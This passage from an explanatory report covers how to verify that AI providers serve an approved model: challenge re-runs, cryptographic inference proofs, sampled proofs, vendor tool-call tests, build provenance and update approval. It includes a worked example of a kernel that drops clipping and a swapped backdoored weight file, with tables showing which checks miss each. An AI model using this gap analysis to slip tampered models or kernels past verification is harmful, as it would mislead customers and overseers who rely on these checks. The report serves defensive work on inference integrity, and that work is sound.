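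Yao and colleagues avoided most of this difficulty in their tests by using 32-bit arithmetic, turning off autotuning and turning on deterministic library settings. These settings added 0.3 per cent to Qwen3-8B's response time, not counting the overhead of 32-bit numbers, which take twice as much memory as the usual 16-bit ones. Rounding a single result to BF16, a 16-bit format, can change it by up to 0.4 per cent, so the tolerances would have to be much wider.

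### Who has to be watching

TAO depends on someone re-running the request before the deadline. The challenger needs the weights, the graph and about as much computing power as the provider, so the method suits public models or auditors with special access. A customer who acts on an answer before the deadline risks a challenger later proving it wrong. If the final check goes to the committee, most of its members must be honest.

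Once a dispute starts, finding the operation costs the challenger between 0.39 and 1.24 times as much computation as running the model once. The larger cost is checking enough answers to discourage cheating. If there are no false alarms, honesty pays when

penalty > money saved by cheating / probability of getting caught

If a provider saves 1 cent per request by using a smaller model and faces a 5 per cent chance of getting caught, the penalty has to exceed 20 cents to make the switch unprofitable on average. Yao and colleagues argue that a targeted attack would cost far more than the provider earns from the request, though that may not deter a saboteur.

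### Proofs that need no second run

A cryptographic proof of inference removes the need for a challenger. The provider commits to the weights once, then attaches to each answer a proof that the committed model produces that answer from the given input. The verifier needs the commitment, the input, the answer and the proof, but not the weights or a GPU. If the proof is zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing about the weights beyond what the commitment and the answer already reveal.

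Checking can be much cheaper than computing. Suppose a provider claims that multiplying the matrix A, with rows 1 2 and 3 4, by B, with rows 5 6 and 7 8, gives C, with rows 19 22 and 43 50. The verifier picks a random vector, say r = (1, 2), and calculates

A(B·r) = A·(17, 23) = (63, 143)

C·r = (63, 143)

The results agree. If the provider had claimed 51 instead of 50, the second line would have given (63, 145). For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, this check takes about 50 million multiplications, compared with 69 billion for the full product. The provider has to commit to C before learning r, because otherwise it could choose a wrong C that passes.

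Proof systems apply the same principle to a whole network, and they avoid a live exchange by deriving the random numbers from a hash of the provider's commitments. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that works backwards from the answer, reducing each claim about a layer's output to a claim about its input. For functions such as exponentials, the proof shows that each result appears in a table of correct values. These steps can take most of the proving time. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which proves how a model was trained, softmax took 56 to 64 per cent of the proving time for 512 tokens.

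The proof is about the result, so it doesn't matter which compiler or kernel produced that result. If a poisoned kernel corrupted the result, the provider would have no realistic chance of producing a valid proof for it.

### Why the proofs use integers

These proofs use whole numbers modulo a large prime. Floating-point arithmetic is hard to express in that form because each addition aligns two numbers of different scale and rounds the result, and the proof would have to describe every step. It would also have to fix the order of every sum, but ordinary kernels change that order depending on the load.

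Researchers therefore usually replace the model with an integer version. This creates another risk, because numbers that differ by a multiple of p count as equal. If p were 7, a provider could claim 10 where the right answer was 3. Solberg uses p = 2,130,706,433 and proves limits on the intermediate values so they can't wrap round in this way.

Integer addition gives the same result in any order as long as the sums fit in the format, so batch size, kernel fusion and the choice of GPU no longer change the answer. A verifier can therefore require identical bits without restricting how kernels split up their sums.

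The drawback is that the integer version is a different model. Solberg's version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same token as the 16-bit original at 86.3 per cent of positions. It scored 81.8 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 83.2 per cent for the original. The proof is meaningful to customers only if the provider serves them the integer version. In Solberg's tests, the integer version was slightly faster than an 8-bit floating-point version when generating one answer at a time, but ran at only 79 per cent of that version's speed when generating 32 at once.

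### What a proof costs

In 2024, the zkLLM system took 803 seconds to prove one pass through Llama-2-13B, plus 986 seconds to commit to the weights. According to Solberg, the 803 seconds covered 2,048 tokens, and zkLLM commits to a model only once. Karvonen and colleagues repeat an estimate, based on these times, that a 2,000-token answer would take 18 days to prove and 23 days to commit, which looks far too high.

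Anthropic released a much faster system, FlashProve, in November 2026. It proves inference for an integer version of Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses about 17 billion for each token. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Anthropic figures reported in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

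| | zkLLM (2024) | FlashProve (2026) | Sable (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-2-13B | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen2.5-32B |
| GPU | One A100 | One H100 | One RTX PRO 6000 |
| Tokens in one run | 2,048 | 24 requests of 1,024 | 4,096 |
| Proving time | 803 s | 223 s | 92.5 s |
| Proof size | 183 kB, on a 7B model | 19 MB per request | 141 MB |
| Checking time | 2.4 s, on a 7B model | 17 s | 19 s |
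| Hides the weights | Yes | Yes | No |

Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) puts FlashProve's overhead at 72 to 94 times the GPU time of ordinary serving. Sable takes about 50 times as long as its own integer serving engine and about 90 times as long as a fast 8-bit one. Solberg estimates a price of 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. That may be acceptable for a safety evaluation or a disputed answer, but not for every conversation.

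The two 2026 systems also differ in how much of a reply they check. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token, so a valid proof wouldn't expose a change elsewhere in the reply. An optional setting checks every token but accepts some that aren't the model's first choice. Sable covers every generated token, the random sampling and where the answer stops. But its proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 of them would therefore reveal a secret model's weights.

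FlashProve has the same mismatch with ordinary serving. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that Anthropic compared 192 replies from a floating-point version of the model with the integer version's first choices. None matched at every position, although nobody had tampered with them.

The software that checks the proofs can also contain mistakes. Anthropic's team proved the security of FlashProve's protocol in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, but according to Help Net Security, it doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match.

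### Proving only a sample

Checking part of the calculation is much faster. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to all the intermediate values and reveals only those on a path through the network. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds and checking took 12, whereas zkLLM took 388 seconds to produce a proof for Llama-2-7B. A wrong value that doesn't affect the chosen path would go unnoticed.

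*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a single-author preprint, combines random sampling with rounding limits like TAO's. The server runs its normal floating-point kernels and records their inputs and outputs. Afterwards, a hash selects random blocks of the calculation, and a zero-knowledge proof shows that each selected result lies within the rounding error allowed for that operation. The method needs neither an integer model nor a challenger, but it is still slow, taking 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with 0.6 billion parameters.

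By default, the method is designed to detect a provider only if at least half the computation or half the tokens are wrong. It takes 105 random samples from each of three groups, or 315 in total. If half the blocks are bad, the chance that 105 samples all miss them is 2⁻¹⁰⁵, so even a provider who made 2⁶⁴ attempts would have less than a 1 in 2⁴⁰ chance of success. Lowering the threshold from half to a tenth raises the total to 2,073 samples and requires about 6.6 times as much proving work. Even then, a saboteur who changed one sentence in a long answer could pass.

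## How should a legitimate update be approved?

Every check described so far compares a running server with something people approved earlier, such as a hash, a set of weights or a noise threshold. Serving software changes often, so someone has to keep approving new versions. If they approve a faulty one, the server will match its reference and most later checks will pass.

### Three honest changes that went wrong

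Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. The company blames its own infrastructure for all three. It runs Claude on Amazon, Nvidia and Google chips, which need different optimisations, and aims for the same quality on each.

The first fault began on 5 August, when a routing error sent about 0.8 per cent of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer texts. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to load balancing, and the share rose to 16 per cent in the worst hour. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users got bad answers repeatedly.

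On 25 August, Anthropic deployed a wrong setting to its TPU servers, which use Google's AI chips. A performance optimisation then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. For example, a user who asked a question in English might see Thai characters in the middle of the answer. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

The third fault came from an attempt to fix an older one. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. The model calculates probabilities in the 16-bit format BF16, but the TPU compiler, XLA, may run some operations in 32 bits because the chip handles those faster. Two operations could therefore identify different tokens as the most probable. As a simplified example, suppose one step calculates the highest probability as 0.4010, while another uses the same number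 rounded to 0.4004. A rule that keeps only tokens at or above 0.4010 would then discard the most probable token.

Anthropic's engineers added a workaround for a problem in their sampling code. In late August 2025, they rewrote the code to remove the cause and took out the workaround, which they thought was no longer necessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a compiler bug in approximate top-k, an operation that quickly finds the most probable tokens and is supposed to make mistakes only among the least probable ones. For some batch sizes and model configurations, the operation returned completely wrong results. The bug came and went depending on which operations ran before and after approximate top-k and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspects that it affected two other models. The company went back to the old code,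 then switched to an exact version of the operation, which is slightly less efficient.

Before a release, Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, has engineers make spot checks, and tries the new version on a small "canary" group. These checks missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The symptoms also differed between platforms, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read.

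Benchmarks are poor at finding such faults because a fault can lower the score by less than the score varies by chance. Suppose a model answers 80 per cent of 1,000 questions correctly. Its score varies by about 1.3 percentage points from one random set of questions to another, but a fault that ruins 0.8 per cent of answers lowers it by only about 0.6 points.

Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working implementations from broken ones, and plans to run quality tests continuously on its production systems. It also tests for unexpected characters before deployment.

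Attestation would not have revealed any of these faults, because the servers were running software that Anthropic had approved. Replaying the sampler's random choices could have exposed the third fault, because losing the most probable token often leaves a large gap between the token returned and the one expected. But the reference used for comparison would have needed to be free of the same bug. Anthropic's test case for the bug gave correct results on a CPU, so a CPU reference might have worked.

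### When other companies run the model

The developer of an open model has less control because other companies choose the serving software. Moonshot AI, which makes the open model Kimi K2, compared other providers' versions of the model with its own service. According to Karvonen and colleagues, some providers' versions were only 61 to 72 per cent similar to Moonshot's on coarse statistics about tool calls (the model's requests to use outside software such as a search engine).

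EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* describes an adapted version of Moonshot's test. It sends the same prompts to a provider and compares the provider's tool calls with recorded ones from the official service. One measure, called F1, is

2 × prompts where both call a tool / (prompts where the official service does + prompts where the provider does)

If the official service calls a tool on 1,000 prompts, the provider calls one on 900, and 800 of those prompts are the same, the score is (2 × 800)/(1,000 + 900), or 84 per cent. The test also checks whether each call has the required format.

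A low score doesn't show that a provider cheated. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that many complaints about a later model, K2 Thinking, came from wrong sampling settings. Moonshot's own service now enforces a temperature of 1.0 in thinking mode. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, which describes debugging tool calls on that engine, advises users to choose copies of Kimi K2 with updated chat templates. A chat template turns a conversation into the text that the model reads, so an old one can change the answers even if the weights and kernels are correct.

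Moonshot has since released a broader set of six checks. One, which a provider must pass before the others begin, confirms that the provider enforces the right settings. Another uses long answers to maths problems, which can expose errors in the attention cache and damage from quantisation that short tests miss. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each, or 240 GPU-hours. Moonshot also lets providers test models before release, so they can find faults before customers do.

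### Declaring and rebuilding the change

An approval should begin with a written declaration of what the update changes and what it leaves unchanged. For a new attention kernel, the declaration might state that the kernel is mathematically equal to the old one over the real numbers, and that the weights, number formats and sampling settings are the same. It should include compiler options, because XLA's default allowed higher precision than the source code specified. It should also list any workaround the update removes, along with a test that reproduces the original problem.

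Someone other than the supplier should then rebuild the software from source and compare hashes. This requires a reproducible build, which few services offer. *OpenPcc* surveyed six existing designs for confidential inference and found none with a complete serving stack that an outsider could rebuild and match to its measurement.

If nobody else can rebuild the software, the verifier has to rely on provenance, a record of who built it, by what process and from which inputs. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a public specification for such records. Its Build track defines three levels above having no record. At level 1, the record may be unsigned, so it helps to catch mistakes but is easy to forge. At level 2, a hosted build service signs the record, and if anyone changes the software after the build, it no longer matches the signed record. Level 3 also protects the build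 itself by keeping the signing key away from the project's build steps and preventing one build from influencing another, for example through a shared compile cache.

The same software may carry several signatures, and each answers a different question.

| Signed record | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| SLSA level 2 provenance | Which build service produced the file, and that nobody has changed it since | Whether someone interfered during the build |
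| SLSA level 3 provenance | The same, with strong protection during the build | Whether the source code is correct or malicious |
| Signature on the model's weights | That the key holder approved these exact files | Whether the model has a backdoor, and whether a server has loaded it |
| Signature on a reference value | That the approver accepts this measurement | Whether the approver checked it properly |
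| Attestation quote | Which measurements the hardware recorded | Whether the measured software is good, and what the server generated later |

SLSA's build levels no longer include requirements for source code, which now have a separate track. An insider who gets a malicious kernel into the official source code can therefore obtain valid build level 3 provenance for it.

### Testing the change and measuring its noise

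Next, the approver tries to prove that the new code is equivalent to the old. For kernels that the proof tools support, a proof over the real numbers covers every input. Other code needs tests on each type of chip and each batch size the server uses. Anthropic's top-k bug appeared only at some batch sizes, so a test at one size could easily have missed it.

An approximate operation needs a different test, because its output may legitimately differ from the exact operation's. The approver can write down which errors are acceptable and test for the rest. For example, approximate top-k may leave out an improbable token but must never lose the most probable one. The approver can check this on millions of artificial score lists, including lists with ties, using little compute.

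The approver also has to measure the new version's rounding noise, because approving a noisy version loosens every later check. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a server with undeclared 8-bit weights looked less noisy than the honest A100. On the 8-bit server, 1 token in 100 had a gap above 0.41, compared with 0.61 on the A100. A threshold on this measure that accepted the A100 would also accept the 8-bit weights.

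A noisy version also requires larger activation fingerprints. For the verifier to detect an 8-bit attention cache with an AUC of 0.999, the provider had to send 0.28 bytes per token when both used the same type of GPU. When the provider used an A100 and the verifier used an H200, it had to send 7.25 bytes per token, about 26 times as much.

The approver can limit the damage by setting a separate threshold for each approved set-up instead of one for all. The verifier then needs reliable evidence of which set-up the server uses, since a cheating provider would claim to use the noisiest one. Attestation can supply some of this evidence.

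Noise can also build up over successive updates. If each release may change a score by 0.1 from the previous release, ten releases could change it by 1 without any of them failing. The approver should therefore compare each new version with a fixed original as well as with its predecessor. A deliberate change to the model itself requires a new original.

### Who may sign reference values

Anyone who can sign reference values can approve tampering. An attacker with the signing key doesn't have to break attestation or forge a proof, because every server will accept the malicious version as correct. Even a careful approver can approve a malicious update if the only test results come from the team that wrote it.

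One defence is to require several signatures, such as any three from a group of five organisations. An attacker then needs three keys, and updates can still be approved if two keys are lost. But the extra signatures add little if all the signers rely on the same build and test report. At least one signer should rebuild the software independently, and another should run the tests on separate machines.

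*OpenPcc* relies on outside companies to vouch for the hardware, and the same approach makes sense for reference values. A provider can propose a new value, and an outside organisation can decide whether to sign it before it goes into a public release log.

Besides a hash, a published entry should contain the version number, the hash of the weights, the permitted hardware and settings, the noise threshold, and links to the provenance and test results. Otherwise a server could combine two approved parts that nobody has tested together, such as a new kernel and an old sampler.

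### Rolling out the new version and retiring the old one

The operator should install the update on a few servers first and compare their answers with the reference before adding more. These servers need realistic loads, because a server with little traffic may never reach the batch size that triggers a bug. The operator should also repeat the comparison after routing changes. A load-balancing change at Anthropic once made an existing fault about twenty times as common without altering any kernel.

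During the rollout, the verifier has to accept both versions. Afterwards, it should reject the old one, whose signature is still valid, by raising the minimum version number it accepts. The host operator must not control where this minimum is stored. If it were on the server's ordinary disk, someone could restore an old copy of the disk and bring back the old minimum along with the old software. The key-release authority and the user's device are better places to store it.

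Withdrawal takes effect only when clients check again. In *OpenPcc*, a verified attestation result lasts for five minutes, so a client might keep sending requests to a withdrawn server for up to that long. The prototype also accepts hardware platforms that Intel's service labels "OutOfDate", which keeps more servers available but may let in some with known weaknesses.

Blocking old versions can get in the way of an emergency repair. Anthropic dealt with its faults partly by going back to earlier code. The approver can still do this without lowering the minimum version m by reissuing the old code under a new number. If release 41 works and release 42 is faulty, the approver republishes release 41's code as release 43 and raises m to 43. The check will then reject both release 42 and the original release 41. The approver should still test release 43, because other parts of the system may have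 changed since release 41.

The operator also has to remove retired kernels from compile caches. If a cache entry's signature doesn't include a version number, the server could load an old kernel after booting the new release.

### One fused kernel, three versions

Suppose a supplier proposes to replace several attention kernels with one fused kernel. The model clips each number in its queries and keys to between −8 and 8 before comparing them. The update could take three forms. The first is legitimate and changes only the rounding. The second leaves out the clipping step. The third uses the first update's kernel but also loads a different weight file, from a slightly retrained copy of the model with a backdoor.

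Suppose a query is 2 and two earlier tokens have keys of 10 and 7. Without clipping, the attention scores are 2 × 10 = 20 and 2 × 7 = 14, and softmax gives the first token 99.8 per cent of the attention. Clipping reduces the 10 to 8, so the first score falls to 16 and the first token gets 88 per cent. If all the numbers are between −8 and 8, the two kernels agree apart from rounding. When only one token in 100,000 has a number outside that range, a test on 10,000 tokens has a 90 per cent chance of missing the error.

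An honest developer could make this mistake. vLLM ignored a similar limit in the OLMoE model until a comparison tool revealed the difference.

The table shows what happens when an approver compares each update with the old release.

| Check | Honest fused kernel | Clipping left out | Weights swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLSA provenance | Valid | Valid | Valid, but may not cover the weights |
| Benchmarks | Pass | Probably pass | Probably pass |
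| Launch measurement, if the kernel is in the measured image | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
| Launch measurement, if the kernel comes from a cache | No alarm | No alarm | Alarm only if it covers the weights |
| Log of kernel hashes | Unfamiliar hash | Unfamiliar hash | Unfamiliar hash |
| Hash of the weights | Match | Match | Alarm |
| Graph comparison | Match, if the rules cover this fusion | No match, if the graph shows the clipping | Match, unless it also compares the weights |
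| Equivalence proof for the kernel | Succeeds, if the tool supports the kernel | Fails | Succeeds |
| Exact re-run on the old release | Alarm, because of rounding | Alarm | Alarm |
| Comparison of outputs within a noise threshold | Pass | Alarm only if a test input exceeds the limit by enough | Probably an alarm after many tokens |
| Search for the first faulty operation | Finds nothing | Finds attention, if a test input exceeds the limit by enough | Finds the first operation with clearly altered weights |
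| Cryptographic proof for an integer version | Valid | No valid proof if the answer changes | No valid proof if the answer changes |

Several checks raise an alarm for all three updates, so they can't distinguish the honest one from the two bad ones. The equivalence proof detects the missing clipping step, because a key of 10 is enough to show that the kernels differ. It doesn't detect the swapped weights, because the kernel treats its inputs as arbitrary numbers. The hash of the weights detects the swapped weights but not the missing clipping step. An approver who requires both checks would reject the two bad updates and could accept the honest one, then measure its rounding noise and publish its new reference values.

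If the approver skips the proof and accepts the kernel that omits clipping, even an exact re-run will match from then on, because the reference implementation will omit it too. Comparing the output with that of an independent implementation might still reveal the error.
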